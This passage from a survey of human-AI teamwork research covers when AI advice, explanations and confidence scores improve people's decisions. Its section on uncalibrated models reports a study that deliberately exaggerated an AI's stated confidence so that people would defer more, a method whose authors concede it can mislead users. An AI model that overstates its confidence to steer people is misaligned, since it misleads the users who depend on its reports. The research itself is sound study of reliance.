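Bansal and colleagues removed this problem by giving people an AI about as accurate as they were. Each of the 1,626 participants, about 100 per condition, judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative, did the same with book reviews, or answered logic questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools. The researchers chose 50 reviews of each kind and 20 LSAT questions so that the AI was right on 84% of each set of reviews and 65% of the LSAT questions. In pilot tests, people alone had scored 87% on beer reviews, 85% on book reviews and 67% on LSAT questions.

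Participants learned after every item whether they had been right. On the reviews, they earned an extra bonus for scoring above 90%, which they could not do by copying the AI.

One group worked alone, and the other four saw the AI's answer and its confidence. The second group saw nothing more. The third also saw an explanation of the AI's answer. On the reviews, the explanation highlighted the words that had most influenced the AI, and on the LSAT it was a short written argument. The fourth group saw explanations for the AI's two most probable answers, so a review might have some words highlighted as positive and others as negative. The fifth saw an explanation for one answer when the AI was confident and for two when it was not.

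The researchers knew of no program that could write reasonable LSAT arguments, so one of them wrote them by hand. For the correct answers, the researcher shortened the explanations in a preparation book. For the wrong answers, the researcher made up supporting arguments of the same tone and length. On the reviews, another group saw highlights that a person had chosen.

### More agreement, but no more accuracy

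On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI alone 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were right 89% of the time. Teams did better than either people or the AI alone on all three tasks, in every condition.

No kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate on any task than seeing the AI's confidence alone, even when a person had chosen the highlights. On the beer reviews, people who saw both the AI's confidence and an explanation of its answer were right 88% of the time.

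The averages combine two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the LSAT, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong, because they agreed with it more often either way. The AI was right on 42 of the 50 reviews, so a drop of about five points in people's accuracy on the other 8 would cancel a one-point gain on the 42. A team's overall accuracy can therefore stay the same while people become noticeably worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

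As the researchers intended, switching between one and two explanations made people agree with the AI less often when it was unsure. But the AI was still right about most of those reviews, so people needed to disagree about the ones it got wrong, not just disagree more often.

Confidence was also a hard baseline to beat. The researchers had adjusted the AI's confidence scores to match its accuracy more closely, and they set the switching point at the median score. In each of the two sets of reviews, the AI was right on 24 of the 25 above that point and 18 of the 25 below it. Someone who accepted the AI's answers on the first group and read the second carefully would already have had most of the available help. Some participants did roughly this. In a sample of written comments, 90 participants mentioned using the confidence scores, and 27% of them had a cutoff below which they distrusted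 the AI.

Participants liked some of the explanations anyway. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the switching display with human-chosen highlights called the AI's assistance useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only its confidence. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, where 27 people saw an AI's answer to a visual puzzle and then its explanation. Their accuracy rose from 37.0% to 49.8% when they saw the answer and was 48.8% after the explanation. Their confidence in their own answers rose only after they saw the explanation.

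### Why the book reviews left less room

Seeing the AI's answer and confidence made people about 20% more accurate on the LSAT than people working alone, about 9% more accurate on the beer reviews and about 2% on the book reviews. The AI was equally accurate on both sets of reviews, so its accuracy can't explain why it helped less with the book reviews.

Bansal and colleagues looked for items that people working alone found hard but the AI got right. There were many in the LSAT and the beer reviews but few in the book reviews, where the AI could therefore seldom correct a person's mistake. Participants seem to have noticed this. In the sampled comments, 30% of those who judged book reviews said they had mostly ignored the AI, compared with 23% for beer reviews and 11% for the LSAT.

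It is less clear what kind of mistakes the AI made on the book reviews. Bansal and colleagues write in one place that its errors overlapped more with people's than on the other tasks, and in another that most people working alone were right about the reviews the AI got wrong. The second account fits an exception in the results. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people who saw its explanation were 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. The researchers suggest that people had learned to be careful after seeing obvious mistakes.

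### Who is right when the two disagree

A team can beat both its members only if they make different mistakes and somebody can tell which of them is right. Campagner and colleagues turn this into exact conditions. They assume that the person never changes an answer on which she and the AI already agree. The team then achieves complementary performance if, and only if,

- she keeps her own answer against the AI's more often when she is right than when the AI is right, and
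- she switches to the AI's answer more often when the AI is right than when she is.

The first condition makes the team better than the AI, and the second makes it better than the person.

In the earlier example, the doctor is right on 80 patients in 100 and the classifier on 90. They disagree on 20 patients, and the classifier is right on 15 of these and the doctor on 5. If she picks the right answer for 80% of the patients in each group, she correctly keeps her own answer for 4 patients and wrongly keeps it for 3. She correctly switches to the classifier's answer for 12 and wrongly switches for 1. Both conditions hold, and the team gets 91 patients right, one more than the classifier alone.

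If she judged 75% of their disagreements correctly, she would do no better than if she always sided with the classifier, which is right in 75% of them. The more accurate the AI is compared with the person, the better the person must be at judging disagreements to improve on the AI's results.

The conditions explain why the radiologists reading knee scans did worse than the AI. The table compares these radiologists with doctors who used videos to rate the activity of ulcerative colitis, a bowel disease.

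| When doctor and AI disagreed, the doctor | Knee scans | Colitis videos |
|---|---|---|
| kept her answer and was right | 202 | 494 |
| kept her answer and was wrong | 238 | 345 |
| switched and was right | 46 | 174 |
| switched and was wrong | 21 | 141 |

The radiologists failed the first condition, by 202 to 238. The doctors watching colitis videos met both conditions. Their final answers were right 84% of the time, compared with 83% for their first answers and 80% for the AI. They switched to the AI's answer in only a third of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, but it helped that they were more accurate than the AI to begin with.

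In both studies, doctors occasionally changed an answer on which they and the AI had agreed. Campagner and colleagues give a more general version of the conditions that allows for such changes, and it leads to the same conclusions. The conditions come from counting right and wrong answers, so they hold for any task and any way of reasoning. For the same reason, a hospital can use them to identify which kind of mistake is holding a team back, but not to work out how to prevent it.

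### Errors in common

The number of disagreements depends on how far the two partners' errors overlap. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?*, measure this by the correlation $\rho$ between them. If the person is wrong on a share $e_H$ of cases and the AI on a share $e_M$, both are wrong on

$$e_H e_M + \rho\sqrt{e_H(1-e_H)\,e_M(1-e_M)}.$$

Suppose a person and an AI are each wrong on 20% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 4% of cases and they disagree on 32%. A person who always knew which answer to trust would then improve her accuracy by 16 percentage points. If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, both are wrong on 16.8% of cases and they disagree on only 6.4%, so she could gain at most 3.2 points.

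Guo and colleagues argue that above a certain correlation, no rule for combining the two answers and confidence scores can beat the better partner, because both partners are close to guessing in too many of the remaining disagreements. They assume yes-or-no questions and evidence that follows a bell curve. They exclude discussion, which might lead a person and an AI to an answer that neither had at first.

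Their numerical threshold is not reliable for competent partners. It roughly equals the partners' accuracy when both are equally accurate and little better than chance, but they also apply this rule to partners who are right 80% of the time. For those partners, their own formula gives a threshold of 3.2, which is impossible because a correlation can't exceed 1. There is better support for the general claim that pairs with a lower correlation gain more from combining their answers. In data from 4,000 pairings of a person with an image classifier, combining the answers raised accuracy by 4.2 points for pairs below the threshold and by an insignificant 0.3 points for those above it. A formula combined the answers, so the result shows what gains were possible but not what people would have done with the answers.

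Overlap between a person's evidence and the AI's can also mislead people, because they tend to count shared evidence twice. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a disease that affects one patient in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect it in 70% of the patients who have it and raise a false alarm for 1% of those who don't. After one alarm, the chance that the patient has the disease is 6.5%. After two alarms based on separate evidence, it is 83.1%. But if the AI had read the same X-ray as the doctor and always reached the same verdict, the chance after two alarms would still be 6.5%. A doctor who treated the AI's alarm as independent confirmation would wrongly put it at 83.1%.

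Amin and colleagues calculate how much double counting a team can tolerate. In their model, a person estimates a quantity, and her loss is the square of her error. All the evidence is normally distributed. She knows how precise her own evidence and the AI's are, but she treats them as independent when she already has a share $\lambda$ of the AI's evidence.

The simplest case is one in which her evidence, the AI's evidence and what everyone knew beforehand are all equally precise. If precision is set to 1, the person alone and the AI alone each have an expected loss of 0.5. Together, their loss is

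$$\frac{1}{3} + \frac{2\lambda}{9}.$$

With no overlap, the loss is 0.33, clearly better than the 0.5 of either alone. It rises to 0.5 at an overlap of 0.75, which is no improvement, and to 0.53 at 0.9, which is worse than either alone. A person who allowed correctly for the overlap would still benefit at 0.75, with a loss of 0.47.

The limit of 0.75 applies only to this case, but Amin and colleagues also reach two general conclusions. When more than half of the AI's evidence overlaps with the person's, a weak AI makes her decisions worse. As the AI improves, it eventually does better alone than with her. Both results depend on her continuing to double count. If she learned to recognise when the AI was repeating evidence she already had, the team would remain useful for longer.

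### When the person doesn't know how good the AI is

A doctor with a newly updated classifier knows less than these models assume. Byun and Wilder (2026), in *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, study a person who knows how accurate she is and how the AI's estimates compare with hers, but not how closely the AI tracks the truth. She may be willing to assume only that it is somewhat better than useless. They ask when she can find a way of using the AI that is guaranteed to improve on her own judgement. This goal, called augmentation, is easier to reach than outperforming both her and the AI.

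In their main model, she estimates a number and all errors follow bell curves. She can secure a guaranteed gain if the AI's errors are unrelated to hers or tend to go the other way. If the AI tends to guess too high when she does, the guarantee requires

$$\gamma < \delta \times \text{(share of the variation in her estimates that is error)}.$$

Here $\gamma$ measures how strongly their errors might be correlated, and $\delta$ is the weakest relationship she considers possible between the AI's estimates and the truth. If $\delta$ is 0.6 and half the variation in her estimates is error, $\gamma$ has to be below 0.3. The more similar their errors are, the better the AI or the worse she must be. If she knew exactly how good the AI was, any new information in its estimates would be enough.

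Failing this test means only that she can't be sure the AI would help, not that it would harm her decisions. Still, real cases seem to be difficult. Byun and Wilder compared people's forecasts with those of language models and found that their errors were correlated. Prompting the models to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it.

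### Explanations that make checking easier

If a team's success depends on telling whether the person or the AI is right, an explanation should be most useful when it helps the person check the AI's answer. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues propose in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right. They suspect that the 2021 sentiment task was too easy for explanations to save any work, and that the LSAT arguments were too complicated to check.

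Five experiments with 731 people tested the idea. Participants had to find which of four exits a maze led to, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, while others also saw its route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. Participants practised with feedback but got none during the test.

In small and medium mazes, the drawn route made no reliable difference to over-reliance. In the largest, 50 squares by 50, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. Solving a maze that size takes a long time, but following a line through it is quick. A list of directions ("left, up, right") did not reduce over-reliance compared with no explanation. In the version that made errors most obvious, the line turned blue after crossing a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong answer. Paying people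 50 cents instead of 1 cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

These experiments show that explanations don't necessarily make people too trusting. But the mazes were a favourable case, because every wrong answer came with an explanation that had a visible, decisive fault. On the LSAT questions, the researchers deliberately wrote the arguments for wrong answers in the style of those for right ones. A highlighted word in a review shows what influenced the AI, but the reader still has to decide whether the review is positive.

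Fok and Weld, who both worked on the 2021 study, argue more generally in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) that an explanation helps a decision only as far as it lets the person verify the answer. They sorted 29 earlier results by this standard. In all five where the explanation allowed verification, the person and AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24, 21 showed no such gain, and the remaining 3 showed it without explanations too. The pattern is striking, but the results were already known when Fok and Weld judged which explanations allowed verification, so it is weaker evidence than a successful prediction would be.

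They also think that for most tasks, no explanation can make the AI's answer easy to verify. For example, no explanation lets a judge check whether a defendant will reoffend, even if she can check that he has three earlier convictions. Factual questions are more promising, because the AI can point to a passage that contains the answer. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, summarised in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied less on a language model's wrong answers when they saw sources.

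Language models can now write the LSAT explanations that a researcher had to write in 2021. Cohen and colleagues gave 80 people ten LSAT questions each, along with ChatGPT-5's answers. They chose the questions so that the model was right on 60% of them. One group saw the human-written explanations from the 2021 study.

| What people saw with the AI's answer | Accuracy | Followed the AI when it was right | Corrected the AI when it was wrong |
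|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| Probability of each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Human-written explanation | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

People who read ChatGPT-5's explanations beat the AI by 12.5 points. They lost about 6.5 points by rejecting some of its right answers but gained 19 by correcting wrong ones. They followed the AI when it was right, and corrected it when it was wrong, more often than any other group did. The 2021 study had looked for this pattern and not found it. Perhaps readers can check each step of a good written argument against the question and notice where the argument fails. They still left more than half of the AI's mistakes uncorrected.

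Each condition had only 20 people, and Cohen and colleagues report identical test statistics for accuracy and for error correction, so at least one set is probably wrong. The benefit also did not extend to visual puzzles, where they tested another 100 people with an AI that was again right 60% of the time. On these puzzles, people who read a language model's explanations corrected only 16.2% of the AI's mistakes. This was the lowest share of any group with AI help, but the differences between those groups were not statistically significant.

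## When a less accurate model may be the better teammate

Explanations try to help people judge an AI's answers without changing them. A developer can instead train the AI to do best on the cases where people will rely on it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2021), in *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?*, argue that the most accurate model may not give the best team performance, just as the best-ranked tennis player isn't necessarily the best doubles partner.

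### Accept or solve

In their model, the user sees the AI's recommendation and its confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the task herself. A right decision earns 1 point and a wrong one loses $\beta$ points. If she solves the task herself, she is right with probability $a$ and loses a further $\lambda$ for the time and effort.

| | Decision right | Decision wrong |
|---|---|---|
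| Accept | $1$ | $-\beta$ |
| Solve | $1-\lambda$ | $-\beta-\lambda$ |

Suppose the AI's confidence $p$ is its true chance of being right. Accepting is then worth $p-\beta(1-p)$ on average, and solving is worth $a-\beta(1-a)-\lambda$. She should accept if the first is at least as large as the second, which simplifies to

$$p \ge a - \frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}.$$

In the main experiments, the user is always right when she solves the problem herself ($a=1$), a mistake subtracts 1 point ($\beta=1$) and solving subtracts half a point ($\lambda=0.5$), so the threshold is $1-0.5/2=0.75$. At 75% confidence, accepting earns $0.75-0.25=0.5$ points on average, the same as solving. CAJA, the assembly-line game, fits the same formula. If 4 cents count as one point, then $\beta=4$, $\lambda=1$ and $a=1$, and the threshold is the familiar 80%.

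The threshold falls when the user is less skilled. If she were right only 75% of the time and nothing else changed, the threshold would be 50%. A classifier that answers yes or no is never less than 50% confident in its answer, so she would accept every answer, and the most accurate classifier would be the best teammate.

### Two clusters

When the user solves some cases herself, the AI's answers to those cases don't affect the result. Bansal and colleagues illustrate this with a classifier that has to separate clusters of points with a straight line. The user checks the points near the line because the classifier is unsure about them. The most accurate line classifies clusters A and B correctly but leaves A in the zone she checks. A different line moves A out of that zone but misclassifies B.

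As a made-up example, suppose there are 100 cases, including 20 in A and 20 in B, and both classifiers have low confidence on B.

| | More accurate classifier | Less accurate classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 100 | 80 |
| Cases the user accepts | 60 | 80 |
| Cases she solves | 40 | 20 |
| Points | $60 + 40 \times 0.5 = 80$ | $80 + 20 \times 0.5 = 90$ |

The second classifier makes 20 mistakes, but she accepts none of them. If the classifier were confident about B, she would accept all 20 and finish with only 60 points. The trade-off also depends on the classifier being too simple to get both clusters right with high confidence. One that could draw a curved boundary might manage it.

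### Training for the team's result

Ordinary training tries to improve the model's answers on every case. Bansal and colleagues instead train it to maximise the team's expected utility, which they define for each case as

$$\psi = \begin{cases} (1+\beta)\,q-\beta & \text{if the model's confidence reaches the threshold} \\ (1+\beta)\,a-\beta-\lambda & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $q$ is the probability the model gives to the correct answer. With the values above, the first line is $2q-1$ and the second is always 0.5. Whereas the compatibility penalty protects answers the old model got right, this objective favours cases the user will accept.

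At first the training did not work. Training improves a model through many small adjustments that each raise the objective. When the user solves a case herself, the objective is 0.5 whatever the model answers, so no small adjustment changes it. A new model starts with random settings and is unsure about most cases, so the user would solve most of them herself and the model stayed stuck. The researchers avoided this by training each model for accuracy first and then switching to the new objective.

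### Higher expected utility, lower scores

They tried the method on two artificial datasets and four real ones, with logistic regression and a small neural network. Besides expected utility, they calculated the points the team would actually score under the payoff table. These are the results for logistic regression, before and after retraining:

| Dataset | Accuracy | Expected utility | Scored utility |
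|---|---|---|---|
| Clusters (artificial) | 85.8% → 69.3% | 0.524 → 0.626 | 0.593 → 0.654 |
| Moons (artificial) | 88.5% → 86.5% | 0.687 → 0.766 | 0.790 → 0.784 |
| FICO credit risk | 72.9% → 48.2% | 0.487 → 0.500 | 0.575 → 0.500 |
| German credit | 75.4% → 73.9% | 0.529 → 0.529 | 0.594 → 0.575 |
| Reoffending | 66.9% → 49.9% | 0.485 → 0.500 | 0.520 → 0.500 |
| Hospital deaths | 88.1% → 87.7% | 0.694 → 0.760 | 0.800 → 0.765 |

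Across both kinds of classifier, expected utility rose in 10 of the 12 comparisons. Scored utility fell on all four real datasets with both kinds. No people took part, so even the scores assume a user who follows the rule exactly. (In their text, Bansal and colleagues give the new expected utility on the clusters as 0.606. Their tables consistently give a gain of 0.102, which makes it 0.626, so the figure in the text is probably a mistake.)

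On the FICO and reoffending data, the retrained classifier gave low-confidence predictions for every case, so the user solved everything herself and earned 0.5. With the original classifiers, the utility scored from the payoff table had been 0.575 and 0.520, so retraining removed a benefit. Bansal and colleagues instead see the result as a sign that some tasks may be better without an AI, because expected utility with the original classifiers had been below 0.5.

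They describe the disagreement between the two measures as a known kind of mismatch in machine learning. Some of it comes from the formula itself. Take 100 cases on which a calibrated model is 80% confident. A user who accepts all of them gets 80 right and 20 wrong, which earns 0.6 points per case, more than the 0.5 from solving. The formula credits each right answer with only 0.6 points and charges each wrong one 0.6, for an average of

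$$0.8 \times 0.6 - 0.2 \times 0.6 = 0.36.$$

Accepting the model's advice scores lower on this measure than solving the problem oneself until the model is about 85% confident, even though the user's own rule is to accept at 75% or above. Training can therefore raise the score by lowering the model's confidence on cases where its advice was worth taking.

The researchers cut each dataset down to two features and searched exhaustively for the best straight-line classifier, to rule out the possibility that training had got stuck. Expected utility rose on all six datasets, but scored utility fell on five. When they searched directly for the highest scored utility, the gain on new cases from the real datasets was never more than 0.007. There may have been little to gain on these tasks, at least with such simple classifiers. In an earlier version of the paper, *Optimizing AI for Teamwork* (Bansal,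 Nushi and colleagues, 2020), they trained on the logarithm of the utility instead, and the gains on the real datasets were also small, at most 0.018.

The two clusters prove that a less accurate model can be the better teammate, but the experiments give little evidence that this method finds such models in real data.

### If the user does not follow the rule

The method assumes that the user is rational and accepts advice whenever the payoffs favour it. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised their accuracy by 21 percentage points, but they gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight that a rational user would.

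This kind of distrust reduces the benefit of team training. If the user in the two-cluster example accepted only half of the confident answers and solved everything else herself, she would earn 65 points with the more accurate classifier and 70 with the less accurate one, so the advantage would fall from 10 points to 5. Bansal and colleagues suggest adding a probability of acceptance to the model, estimated from people's past behaviour.

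Persuading people to trust the AI more does not always help. Kong and colleagues estimate that the best level of trust would have added about 2.6 percentage points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama. In their model, some distrust can even help a person who double-counts evidence that she and the AI both have.

### If the confidence is wrong, or people ignore it

The user must also be able to trust the confidence the AI reports. If a model is right only 60% of the time when it reports 80% confidence, she will accept its advice and earn 0.2 points per case instead of 0.5.

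Calibration on average isn't enough either. Suppose a classifier that reports 80% confidence is right about 95% of younger patients and 65% of elderly ones, with equal numbers of each. It is calibrated overall, but accepting its advice on elderly patients earns only 0.3 points. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (2026) analyzes systems that assign each case to the person or the model, and finds that the part making the assignment has to be calibrated well enough to identify where each is better.

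Real people may not respond to accurate confidence as the model assumes. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, had people answer questions about paintings, cities, sarcasm and income by moving a pointer along a scale, then showed them advice and let them adjust their answer. People adjusted it in only 35% to 56% of cases, depending on the task. The researchers used these data to work out how to exaggerate the advice's confidence so that people would use it better.

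In new experiments, exaggerating the AI's confidence generally helped. Among British participants, who judged paintings and cities, it raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points. The advice on these tasks was right about 90% of the time, far more often than people working alone, so participants may simply have deferred to it more, as in the early experiments on explanations. Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that the method can mislead users and don't recommend it for practical use. They also didn't test whether people would learn to discount the exaggerated figures.

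### If the user is better at some cases than others

The last assumption is that the user is equally good at every case. Mahmood, Lu and Yin (2024), in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, dropped this assumption and tested the result on people. Participants were shown pictures and had to identify either one of five everyday objects or one of five dog breeds. In a pilot study, people working alone were right about 86% of the objects and 46% of the dogs. With the payoffs above, someone with those accuracies should accept advice about objects when the AI is at least 61% confident and advice about dogs when it is at least 21% confident, so a single threshold would suit them poorly.

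Mahmood and colleagues assumed that people take advice only when their confidence in their own answer is below some threshold. If that threshold is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, a person with confidence $C$ takes the advice with probability $1-C$. The researchers therefore gave each training picture a weight of $1-C$, estimating $C$ from how much people in the pilot study agreed on its label, so pictures that nearly everyone labelled the same way got very little weight.

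They then gave 130 people help from either an ordinary model or the reweighted one.

| | Ordinary model alone | Reweighted model alone | People with ordinary model | People with reweighted model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects | 86% | 63% | 82% | 86% |
| Dogs | 61% | 71% | 55% | 64% |
| All pictures | 73% | 67% | 68% | 75% |

The reweighted model was less accurate but made the better teammate, and people who used it did better than either model alone. It was much worse on objects, but this didn't hurt the team's performance, presumably because people could tell a golf ball from a parachute without help.

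This is much stronger evidence than the 2021 simulations, but the researchers stopped training when a model reached 65% accuracy, about the level of people working alone. They did so because fully trained models would have been extremely accurate and left people little to add. A developer who can use a fully trained model has no reason to prefer the 67% one.

### Switching between agreeing and correcting

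A model that concentrates on difficult cases will make more mistakes on easy ones, where users are most likely to notice. In *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) argue that these mistakes can reduce users' trust in the model. They assume that a person always keeps an answer she is confident about and, when unsure, follows the AI with a probability equal to the share of her confident answers that it agrees with.

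Suppose that when a user is unsure, the AI is right 80% of the time and she is right 50% of the time. Suppose also that she follows the AI on these cases as often as it agrees with her confident answers. If it disagrees with 40% of her confident answers, she will follow it on 60% of the unsure cases and get $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.5 = 68\%$ of them right. If it disagreed with only 10%, she would get 77% right. A single model may be unable to both agree with her when she is confident and correct her when she is unsure, because the two goals can conflict during training.

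Amin and colleagues therefore train two models. The aligned one learns to give the answers people give when they are confident, and the complementary one learns to be right where people are unsure. For each case, the system shows the more confident model's answer, so it doesn't need a measure of the user's confidence. They tested this adaptive ensemble on the same kinds of pictures, with simulated people who were right 65.1% of the time without help.

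| System | AI alone | Simulated team |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 69.9% | 69.1% |
| Aligned model | 61.7% | 60.7% |
| Complementary model | 61.0% | 70.0% |
| One model trained for the team | 65.0% | 70.9% |
| Adaptive ensemble | 82.6% | 75.1% |

The team with the ensemble was 6.0 percentage points more accurate than the team with the ordinary model and 4.2 points more accurate than the team with the single model trained for the team. (Amin and colleagues report these as relative gains of 9% and 6%.) But the ensemble alone was right 82.6% of the time, and adding the simulated person lowered that by 7.5 points, so the team achieved augmentation without complementary performance.

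Each of the ensemble's two models is weaker than the ordinary one, but together they are almost 13 points more accurate, so the ensemble isn't a less accurate teammate either. Some of the team's gain may come from better advice. Comparing the ensemble with an ordinary model that was also right 82.6% of the time would show how much the switching contributes.

The simulation also makes agreement look harmless, because the simulated users never change an answer they are confident about, as real people sometimes do. In the behaviour that Vodrahalli and colleagues modelled from their data, people changed their answers most when confident advice contradicted them. An AI that agrees with a confident user who is wrong cannot correct her. If she doesn't know that it has learned to repeat people's usual answers, she may also take its agreement as independent confirmation.

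## Testing the person who has the AI: patients, judges and radiologists

Simulated users behave as their designers expect, so they can't show what a patient or a judge will do with a real system. Researchers have to test real people with and without the AI. Four studies did this with members of the public asking a chatbot about symptoms, people answering exam questions, judges deciding on bail and radiologists reading mammograms. Each study randomised something different, so their results support different conclusions.

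### Ten imaginary illnesses

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), previously titled *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine they were ill. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema. The three agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions the symptoms might indicate.

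Participants chose a course of action and named the conditions they had considered. The researchers counted the named conditions as right if at least one was on the doctors' lists. They randomly assigned each participant to GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ (which searches the internet before answering) or a control group. The control group could use anything they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website.

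The researchers also gave the models the full text of each scenario and asked them the same questions.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 94.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 alone | 99.2% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ alone | 90.8% | 55.5% |
| People using any of these models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

The control group chose what to do about as well as the chatbot users did, and was better at naming relevant conditions. Its odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high, which implies a success rate of up to about 48%. Even so, people who had used GPT-4o were more willing than the control group to recommend language models to friends and family for medical purposes.

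### Where the conversations failed

Information was lost in both directions between participants and the models. The models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, but only 66% to 73% of the time in conversation with participants. Participants then left many of these correct suggestions out of their final answers.

Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the user's first message left out information that the model needed, and in 9 of those the user never added any more symptoms. Two participants with the headache scenario sent GPT-4o very similar messages about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. It correctly advised one to seek emergency care but told the other to lie down in a dark room. Only the first had mentioned that the headache came on suddenly, which is a warning sign of bleeding around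 the brain and something a doctor would have asked about.

Participants also struggled to choose among the models' suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were relevant. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, of which 38.7% were relevant, so their choices were little better than random picks from the suggestions.

The usual tests would not have revealed these problems. On medical licensing exam questions about the same conditions, the models sometimes scored above 80% where their users scored below 20%. When the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-4o playing the patient, the simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. They also did well on different scenarios than real people did. In a statement from the University of Oxford (2026), the senior author, Adam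 Mahdi, compares testing with real users to the clinical trials that new medicines have to pass.

The participants were not ill, however. Someone in pain might describe it more fully, or might be too frightened to type much. The comparison with the models alone is also harsh on the participants, because the models received a complete account written by doctors. No patient at home has one, so the 95% isn't a realistic standard for patients using the chatbot. The models also date from 2024. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical benchmarks but don't know whether their users would do better too. A model that asked more questions might recover some of the missing symptoms.

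### Solo ability and collaborative ability

GPT-4o helped people much more in an experiment with exam questions. Riedl and Weidmann analysed a public dataset in which 667 people answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning. Each participant answered three questions alone and then nine more while chatting with a randomly assigned AI, either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B.

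| | AI alone | People alone | Estimated gain for people using the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71% | 55.5% | 24 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39% | 55.5% | 16 points |

These gains, added to people's solo scores, imply about 80% with GPT-4o and 72% with Llama, so people using either model did better than they or the model did alone. Riedl and Weidmann put the difference between the two groups at about six points, compared with 32 points between the models alone. Ranking the models by their solo scores would greatly exaggerate how much it matters which one a person uses.

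Some participants knew more about the subjects, and others were better at getting help from the AI. To separate the two, Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method from educational testing for comparing people who have answered different questions. It assumes that

$$\Pr(\text{right answer}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\text{ability}-\text{difficulty})}}.$$

Riedl and Weidmann estimated two abilities for each person, $\theta$ for working alone and $\kappa$ for working with the AI, and two difficulties for each question, one for each situation. A person whose ability equals the question's difficulty has a 50% chance of getting it right. If her ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73%. About 20 people answered each question, roughly 5 alone and 15 with an AI. This overlap makes it possible to distinguish a weak participant from one who happened to get hard questions.

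The model with two abilities predicted held-out answers better than a model with only one. The correlation between $\theta$ and $\kappa$ was 0.34, so solo ability explained only about 12% ($0.34^2$) of the variation in collaborative ability. But three answers are too few to measure anyone's solo ability precisely. Among participants who had answered six questions alone, the correlation was 0.64, so solo ability explained about 41% of the variation. The true correlation is therefore probably higher than 0.34, though even 0.64 leaves most of the variation unexplained.

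People who did worst alone gained most from the AI. Riedl and Weidmann say that it narrowed the gap in skill by 59%, but that is the fall in variance, which is in squared units. The standard deviation, which is closer to what most people mean by a gap, fell by about 35%. Part of that fall occurred because people who already got most questions right had little room to improve on the test.

To study what makes someone good at working with an AI, Riedl and Weidmann also had language models rate each participant's messages for signs of thinking about what information the AI had and what else it needed. Higher ratings went with better results with the AI, but not reliably with better results alone. This fits the idea that users need a good mental model of the AI. The evidence is indirect because the AI's answer depends on the same messages. A clear, complete message might earn a high rating and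 a good answer whatever its writer was thinking. Riedl and Weidmann accept that they can't show cause and effect.

### Conversation and one-way advice

Participants did better with the AI than alone, even on questions the AI could not solve by itself. The estimated gain on these questions was 0.8 units, enough to raise a 50% chance of a right answer to 69%. Someone who reads the AI's working may spot the step where it goes wrong, or find a useful idea in it.

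Riedl and Weidmann then applied their method to the data from *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, the 2021 study of explanations, in which people saw an AI's advice but could not reply to it. On every item where the AI was wrong, people who had its advice did worse than people working alone. Overall, people with the advice achieved only 21% to 38% of the improvement they would have made by always choosing correctly between the AI's answer and their own.

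The reanalysis also weakens the 2021 finding that teams beat both people alone and the AI alone. When Riedl and Weidmann treated the items as a sample from a larger pool, this finding held for the two sets of reviews but not for the LSAT questions. The study used only 20 LSAT questions, so a different 20 might have produced a different result.

They attribute the contrast between the two datasets to conversation. That is plausible, but the datasets also differ in their questions, participants and AI systems. A cleaner test would use the same questions and randomly assign people either to chat with a model or only to read its answer.

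People did well with GPT-4o here and badly in the medical study, but the tasks were different. An exam question contains everything needed to answer it, and a multiple-choice question even lists the possible answers. Someone with a headache has to work out which facts matter before she can ask a useful question. Success with one kind of task is therefore weak evidence of success with the other, even with the same model.

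### A judge who sometimes sees a score

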